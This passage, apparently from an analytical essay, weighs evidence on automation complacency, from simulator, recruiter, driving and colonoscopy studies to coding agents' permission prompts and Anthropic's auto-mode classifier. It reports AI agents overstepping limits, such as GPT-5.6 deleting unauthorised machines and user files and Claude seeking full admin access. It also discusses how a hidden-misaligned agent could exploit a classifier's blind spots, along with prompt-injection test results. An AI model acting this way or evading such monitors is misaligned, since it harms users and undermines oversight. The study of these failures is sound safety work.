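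Willison's failed forecasts are some evidence that a major attack is less easy or profitable than he feared, since otherwise somebody would probably have carried one out. But they are better evidence of how often attackers have tried than of how well agents would resist them.

The comparison with *Challenger* works best for known weaknesses such as prompt injection. Engineers had measured the erosion, photographed it and argued about it for years, and *Challenger* flew anyway. Many were paying close attention, unlike someone who gets bored watching a reliable machine. The case supports the second link of the storyline, because people took safe returns as evidence of safety. It partly supports the fourth, because they waived the launch constraint each time it might have stopped a flight. It fits the fifth less well, because a failed joint could have killed a crew on the first flight as easily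 as on the twenty-fifth, so the potential damage did not grow as people came to trust the Shuttle more.

Hidden misalignment would be harder to deal with than a faulty O-ring. An O-ring has no aims and could not stay intact just for inspections, so NASA could have recognised the danger by analysing its own records properly. Equally careful analysis could still clear a misaligned AI like Bostrom's seed AI, which behaved well in its sandbox.

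## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

Someone who supervises a reliable machine may have nothing to examine until it fails, unlike NASA's engineers, who could examine the O-rings after every flight and argued about the damage for years. The supervisor may also not be watching when the machine fails. Automation complacency could in this way reduce scrutiny without anyone deciding to. Researchers have looked for it in flight simulators, recruitment, cars and hospitals, and the results are less uniform than in stories about AI.

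### Missed failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to notice themselves.

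For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so people may stop watching even a mediocre machine once its behaviour becomes predictable.

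Workload greatly affected how well participants detected failures. When they only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. When they also had to manage steering and fuel, they seem to have focused on the tasks that obviously needed attention. Most people who supervise software at work also have other work to do.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

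Checking a machine less because it is reliable can be rational. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can either accept a machine's advice or make an effort to find the right answer, which lowers their payoff by C. In a simplified version of the model, the machine is right with probability r and a correct decision is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile only if 1 − r is greater than C. If C is 0.2, advice that is right 75 per cent of the time is worth checking, and the person makes no mistakes because the model assumes that checking always works. If the advice is right 85 per cent of the time, the person accepts it without checking and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so they make worse decisions with the better machine.

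To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a weaker AI, a better one or a virtually perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

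| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Virtually perfect AI | over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI slowed people down, perhaps because they were weighing doubtful advice against their own judgement. The number of times recruiters clicked to read a section of an application did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

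The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, but that result was only at the edge of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He notes that the instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentages given, so nobody can tell which difference affected people.

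Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted all its advice. Overriding it lowered their accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time, so much of their checking made the decision worse. The experiment supports the idea that people work harder with a machine they have been told is less accurate, but it is poor evidence that they trusted the better machine too much.

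### Drivers in their first month

Drivers who stop paying attention put their own lives at risk, which ought to be a stronger incentive than $20. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent Volvo cars to 29 people around Boston for four weeks and filmed them. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane on a highway but still requires the driver to watch the road and hold the wheel. The researchers measured how much of the time drivers were using a phone, eating, grooming or doing something else that took their eyes and hands away from driving:

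| Group | Driving unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Driving unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it in the first fortnight, and less careful in the second. The complacency account would predict this, but there isn't much data behind it. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. On the overall measure, the drop in care was statistically significant for group B but not for group A, although group A's increase in eating, grooming and similar tasks was significant.

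Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, so they didn't need a long run of good experience before their attention drifted. They also drove more on highways than the other groups, had newer software and received different training, and the study can't separate these influences.

The drivers also used the assistance systems slightly less in the second fortnight, when two of the three groups were paying less attention to the road. Scrutiny can fall without a machine's role growing, although the third link of the storyline combines the two changes in a single step.

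Drivers seem to stay more attentive when they still have something to do. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, analysed the first ten of these drivers separately. With adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves steering to the driver, these ten were no more disengaged than when they drove unassisted.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

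Researchers observed the recruiters and drivers while the machine was helping them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) instead studied how well doctors worked without AI once they had become used to it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

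In the three months before they started using AI, 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In roughly the first three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors had become less motivated and focused when they had no AI to rely on.

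The results with the AI switched on complicate this explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though this difference could be chance. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so the assisted rate should have been well above the original unassisted rate. Either the doctors had got so much worse that their decline cancelled out the AI's benefit, or something else had changed.

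The clinics' workload and mix of patients also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors seeing different patients might have found fewer adenomas even if the clinics had never introduced AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

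The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then looked for it in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

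| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The trial could have missed a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23 per cent. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had gained practice since the first phase.

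Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of attention more than a skill, and a hospital that withdrew its AI could expect them to recover. This is some evidence against the fourth link, at least for doctors who learned the job without AI and then used it for a few months. It isn't evidence about doctors who have never worked without AI.

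### What happens as failures get rarer

Supervisors get less practice at catching errors as a machine improves. Someone who reviews 100 decisions each working day by a system that is wrong once in 100 will see about one error a day. If the system improves to one error in 100,000, the reviewer will wait about four years for the next one, and will then have to recognise something they may never have seen.

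Improving a machine can reduce the number of errors that get through even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of them, so 100 get through. A better version makes only 100 errors in the same number of decisions, but the supervisor now misses 60 per cent, so 60 get through. If the supervisor stopped looking altogether, 100 would get through, the same number as before.

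Managers may plan as if the supervisor still caught as large a share of errors as before. If they assume that share is 90 per cent, they will expect only 10 errors to get through when the real number is 60. They might then let the system make larger payments, because its error rate has fallen and a person is still checking it. In the first section's rule for checking, p should be the chance that an error occurs and gets past everyone. A person's name on the approval form is weak evidence that this chance is low.

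### When people lose trust instead

People can also give up on a good machine too quickly. Dell'Acqua contrasts his worry with *algorithm aversion*, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, sometimes their own. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

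If an organisation's leaders reacted like this, the first public failure might end a trust ratchet. They would sometimes be overreacting, as participants did in the experiments when they gave up the more accurate forecaster and so tended to earn less. But Dietvorst's participants could switch freely, whereas a firm that has dismissed its human forecasters may distrust its software just as much and still have to use it.

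The two patterns are compatible because they arise under different conditions. Dietvorst's participants saw each error next to the correct answer. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no sign of it that day, and a driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds on an empty road usually doesn't crash. People are therefore more likely to become complacent about errors they can't see, and to distrust a machine whose errors are obvious. By definition, ordinary use doesn't reveal hidden misalignment, so aversion would offer little protection until the flaw had surfaced.

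Language models make errors that are particularly easy to overlook, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested management consultants, some with access to GPT-4, on a task chosen because the model was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model reached the correct answer less often than those who worked without it. The result shows that even experts with a professional interest in being right can accept plausible errors. It doesn't show that their attention declines over months, because they used the model as an assistant for a single task. There is less controlled evidence about people supervising AI agents, but the next section describes a test that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers.

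Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters were more likely to rely on their own judgement, which helped them when the AI was weaker and hurt them when it was virtually perfect. In Norway, the AI did not improve experienced doctors' results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and some doctors in earlier research found the AI's sound signal disturbing.

All these experiments measure individuals, mostly over an hour to a few months. Even the Norwegian trial ran for less than four years and followed only 13 doctors. An organisation might do better than its members, since a hospital can compare thousands of results and detect a decline that no single doctor would notice. It might also do worse, as NASA did when its managers accepted damage that its engineers had carefully measured.

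### Restoring attention

Training seems to help less than one would hope. All the Volvo drivers had about 90 minutes of individual instruction. For groups A and B, it emphasised what the system could not do, and they were careful for a fortnight before their attention slipped. Group C's drivers, whose instruction emphasised the benefits, were distracted from the start. The warnings may have delayed complacency without preventing it, but this is only a guess because the groups differed in too many other ways. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill.

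Forced checks change behaviour, but people learn to satisfy them. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. When Autopilot could not detect a hand on the wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, it gave increasingly urgent alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while that of escalations fell by 64 per cent.

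The drivers had learned how long they had to respond. Around each alert, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, then nudged the wheel in time. Someone looking only at the escalations would have thought drivers were becoming more attentive, much as Karnofsky's A concluded from a falling incident count that AI was becoming safer. The reminders were also a crude measure of attention, because in about half of the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

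Another approach is to leave people part of the work. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars let them make small steering adjustments without switching the system off were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than other drivers to say they would stay hands-free when traffic became tense. Drivers may not do what they said they would, and more careful people may choose such cars. Dietvorst and his colleagues found in a 2018 study that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Allowing small adjustments might therefore help with both too much trust and too little, but the recruiters' results show that people's adjustments can make a good machine's output worse.

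Managers can also plant errors, as airport security services do when their software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The simulator experiment gives this some indirect support, because people noticed more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. Planting errors is safer than Dell'Acqua's alternative of using a less accurate AI, since someone can remove the planted errors before they do damage.

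Managers could also use planted errors to measure how well their reviewers are doing. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 payments a day and one in 1,000 contains a real error. The reviewer will see about six real errors in 30 working days, and nobody will know how many they missed. If the firm adds two false payments a day, it will have 60 test cases over the same period. A reviewer who catches 45 of them has a detection rate of about 75 per cent, give or take 11 points, which is much better information than a signature on each batch. But the figure applies only to the kinds of error the firm planted. A reviewer who reliably spots duplicate invoices might still approve every payment that a misaligned AI had made to look normal.

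## Coding agents and the disappearing permission prompt

Programmers who use AI agents are in much the same position as the payments reviewer, except that the requests arrive one at a time while the programmers are trying to do something else. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The programmer types an instruction, such as "find out why the login page is slow and fix it". The model chooses an action, perhaps reading a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. This loop, called a turn, ends when the model finishes or asks a question, or when the programmer interrupts it.

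Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

Most of these actions are harmless, but a single command can delete a folder, send private data to a stranger or wipe a live database. A *permission prompt* asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's agent, Codex, asks before acting outside its sandbox, and the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Users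 of either agent can also turn the prompts off altogether.

### More autonomy and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust accumulates steadily.

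Some of the rise may have other causes. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have favoured auto-approval from the start. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves.

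The longest turns also became longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays, perhaps to more tightly defined work.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising, which would be evidence against the storyline's third link.

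The interruptions are weaker evidence of scrutiny than they look, because many had little to do with safety. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped Claude because they already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic also counts interruptions per turn, and a longer turn gives people more opportunities to interrupt. In a later study, it found that experts in a task got about 12 actions from each instruction, while novices got about five. Expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but if experience lengthened turns by as much, the rate of interruption would have fallen from one per 100 actions to one per 133, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled.

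Refusing a permission prompt prevents an action, whereas an interruption may come after the agent has deleted a file. Someone who goes to lunch while an agent runs for 45 minutes can't interrupt it at all. Supervising by interruption works well for mistakes that people can undo, such as a badly written function, which programmers can also catch by running tests before release.

Anthropic looked separately at the wider range of agents that customers build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. These are upper estimates, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible, so these figures do not mean that a third of complex work is dangerous. But approving each step is least practical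 on long tasks, where the programmer may also find it hardest to foresee what the agent will do.

### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic argues that models are given less autonomy than they can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that ability was not the only limit on their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

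The company also cites an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, even very long turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's figure refers to how long the task would take a person rather than how long the model works. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences.

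If the claim is right, it counts against the idea that people routinely trust AI too much. But it concerns what agents can finish, whereas the right level of trust depends on how reliably they finish it and what they might damage along the way. A model can be capable of five-hour tasks and still fail at half of them. People could give an agent too little freedom to tidy up a test program and too much access to a customer database, and an average across millions of sessions would hide both errors. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the view that customers are too cautious.

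### Full access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers in January 2026 that he had decided not to give Codex full access to his computer but changed his mind after two hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* quotes his reason: "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". He worried that, because failures are rare, people would "sleepwalk" into trusting complex models before anyone had built adequate security, and that alignment problems might go unnoticed for weeks or months.

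Altman's account fits the first three links unusually well. He saw good behaviour, took it as a reason for trust and stopped checking, although two hours of it is almost no evidence about a failure that might occur once in 10,000 hours. Convenience mattered too, since he says in a talk transcribed in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI* that his rule lasted only about two hours because the agent was so useful. He adds that people later persuaded him not to leave it running that way, and that he now has two laptops until he works out what to do. So he partly reversed his decision, apparently before any accident.

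Other users remove the prompts because they find them annoying, whether or not they trust the agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes users who respond to frequent requests by switching to full access or writing rules that permit far too much. Others approve commands they don't understand. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes turning on full access because the restricted mode made it awkward for Codex to create files, and then losing about 240 gigabytes of data.

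Many Claude Code users also reduced or removed permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't show whether users trusted the agent or were impatient with the prompts, but the agent can end up with the same powers in either case.

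OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, warned that the model went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though the absolute rate remained low. In one case at OpenAI, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others and ran destructive clean-up on them without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's coding, particularly on long tasks.

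Within days, users reported similar losses. The investor Matt Shumer said GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos said it had cleared a live production database. Shumer acknowledged having turned on full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. A third user recovered his data from backups.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, replied that OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports. It found that the deletions happened most often when users had enabled full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder instead. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes him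 as saying this happened "extremely rarely", but that the model should not behave that way even with full access. OpenAI promised to change the model's instructions, add safeguards and guide more users towards safer settings.

The deletions partly support the fifth link, because a mistake that a sandbox would probably have contained could destroy years of work once the agent had access to everything. But OpenAI had already described the general tendency in public, so it was not really hidden. The folder mix-up was also a mistake, rather than the model pursuing an aim of its own. The episode does show how permissions can stay in place after the evidence for them no longer applies. Anyone who had turned on full access with GPT-5.5 and left it on was giving the same access to a model that was more likely to exceed its instructions.

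Users could revoke those powers in seconds, but that would not restore the files. The description of the fourth link should therefore separate withdrawing an agent's access from repairing what the agent did with it. Repair depends mostly on whether somebody kept a backup.

### A machine takes over the approvals

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that an automated check called auto mode would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code by default. The change began on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users could choose another setting. Large organisations had to opt in at first. In October the company said it was extending the new default to most Claude apps.

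In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier checks actions that could do harm before the agent takes them, and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After repeated blocks, the program goes back to asking the person for permission. For example, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to grant full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

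Anthropic justified the change partly by reporting that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure doesn't by itself show that users had stopped reading the prompts, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to object to some things. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is not a reason to reject a routine command.

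A better test is to give people a command that they should certainly refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never actually ran, whatever the tester decided. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands. Its published totals give the full breakdown:

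| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change. The testers' decline looks like the automation complacency seen in laboratory experiments. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

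Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failure, since testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even near the beginning. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software, or never have thought it was their job to look for danger. In either case, a rest every 20 prompts would help little.

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (top right of the table). They would have refused about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these commands as the rest. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. That is a very small benefit for interrupting someone dozens of times a day, although a more attentive person might add much more.

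### How far the comparison can be trusted

The testers had little to lose, because they were working on somebody else's project in an environment built for a study. A programmer would probably look harder at a command that threatened their own company's database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, and a programmer who has approved thousands of harmless requests over several months might do worse. The test is good evidence that people can miss obvious danger in a permission prompt, but 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch it at work.

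Anthropic therefore also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

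These percentages don't measure how common serious harm was across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer and contained more minor oddities. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have been seriously harmful, despite auto mode's lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode. If people working on important live systems preferred to approve each action themselves, manual sessions would have contained more opportunities for serious damage, however well those users checked.

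The controlled test avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, but its setting was artificial, unlike that of the real sessions. Auto mode came out safer in both, so it is fairly likely to be safer than permission prompts as most people actually use them, though the size of the advantage is much less certain.

Whether auto mode is safer than careful review is a different question. At launch, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could reasonably be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also included only actions that somebody had refused or flagged, so it left out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger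 but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. The company has since improved the classifier, but in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Outside organisations did some of the testing. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it had not. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, the hidden instructions that worry Rehberger and Willison. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83 per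 cent under Codex's similar automatic review, although OpenAI released a new version of that review soon afterwards.

The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4 per cent if every attempt was independent, and about 4 per cent if the repeats added almost no information. Auto mode also explains only part of the low success rate, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average 0.09 per cent of the time with the permission checks turned off.

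Willison accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He would like to believe that Anthropic has solved prompt injection, but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack through third-party software that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, and he still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. Such restrictions would limit the damage even if the person and the classifier both missed the attack.

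### Less scrutiny or better scrutiny?

Auto mode reduces human scrutiny of individual actions almost by definition. OpenAI's version, released in April 2026, stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In their illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. The automatic reviewer allows 713 and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven, so it asks the user about only three.

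Yet the scrutiny that matters for safety is the chance that somebody or something stops a dangerous action, and for ordinary mistakes that chance probably went up. A person may also pay more attention to each request when there are three in a day instead of 720. Designers can also control what an automated reviewer sees. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something, as it might with a person who reads a confident explanation.

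Giving agents more autonomy could cancel the safety gain from auto mode. In Anthropic's test, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers, nearly eight times the 116 that got past the classifier. If people used auto mode to let agents take eight times as many equally risky actions, about the same number of dangerous ones would get through as before. Anthropic advertises that auto mode makes it practical to leave agents running for hours, and that users who have it complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. An increase of that size would leave most of the safety benefit intact. Giving agents access to more valuable systems could erase it much faster, because each failure would do more damage.

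Hidden misalignment is harder for this kind of check to catch. The classifier Anthropic described at auto mode's launch ran on a Claude model, and OpenAI also uses one of its models to review another. A model trained by the same company on similar data may share the agent's blind spots. The 89 per cent figure also comes from commands that researchers planted. A misaligned agent that understood the classifier's weaknesses could choose actions like the 11 per cent it missed.

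Both companies are fairly open about this. Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and said at launch that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. A distracted programmer would probably miss it too, but a human reviewer's mistakes would be less likely to share a cause with the model's misbehaviour.

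A checker from a different company would reduce this risk, though models from different companies may still have learned similar habits from similar text. Firms can also limit what an agent can access, keep backups, and have people read a random sample of completed work. The sample could reveal a kind of error that the classifier consistently allows, though it would not prevent the first accident.

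The decision to adopt auto mode fits the storyline's second link poorly. Anthropic argued that people were checking badly, not that Claude's good record made checking unnecessary, and it added another check. Even so, the change let agents do more without a person. Users once had to choose to give up the prompts, but most new sessions now start without them, so users who want them have to turn them back on. That takes only a moment, but unless users also read the prompts, they would be swapping a check that stopped 89 per cent of the planted commands for one that stopped about 14 per cent.

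## Adoption by people who do not trust the tools

In the storyline, people give AI more to do because its good behaviour has earned their trust. But some users of coding agents gave up permission prompts because the prompts annoyed them. If much of AI's spread has similar causes, the storyline's second link matters less than the scenarios suggest, and a loss of trust might not slow adoption much.

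### What developers say and what they do

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its annual survey since 2023. Use has risen every year, while opinions of the tools have mostly become less favourable:

| Survey | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it | Favourable view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% | 72% |
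| 2025 | 79% | about a third | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% | new question | new question | 62% |

The 2024 figures are the most useful because they seem to cover both use and trust among the same people. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked how far respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a five-point scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". About 37,600 respondents said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the trust question, so it apparently went only to users. Fewer than half of them trusted the output, and nearly a third were using tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

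News reports covered the fall in trust a year later, as did Stack Overflow's own *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Some or all of that fall may come from a change in who answered. Suppose that the 2025 survey put the trust question to everyone, that trust among users had stayed at 43 per cent, and that no non-users trusted AI. Overall trust would then have been 0.79 × 43, or 34 per cent, about what the survey found. The share of respondents with an unfavourable view also rose from 6 to 20 per cent in one year, as it might if the survey had started counting people who avoid AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) suggests that a new neutral answer shifted some responses, but the 2024 questionnaire already had one.

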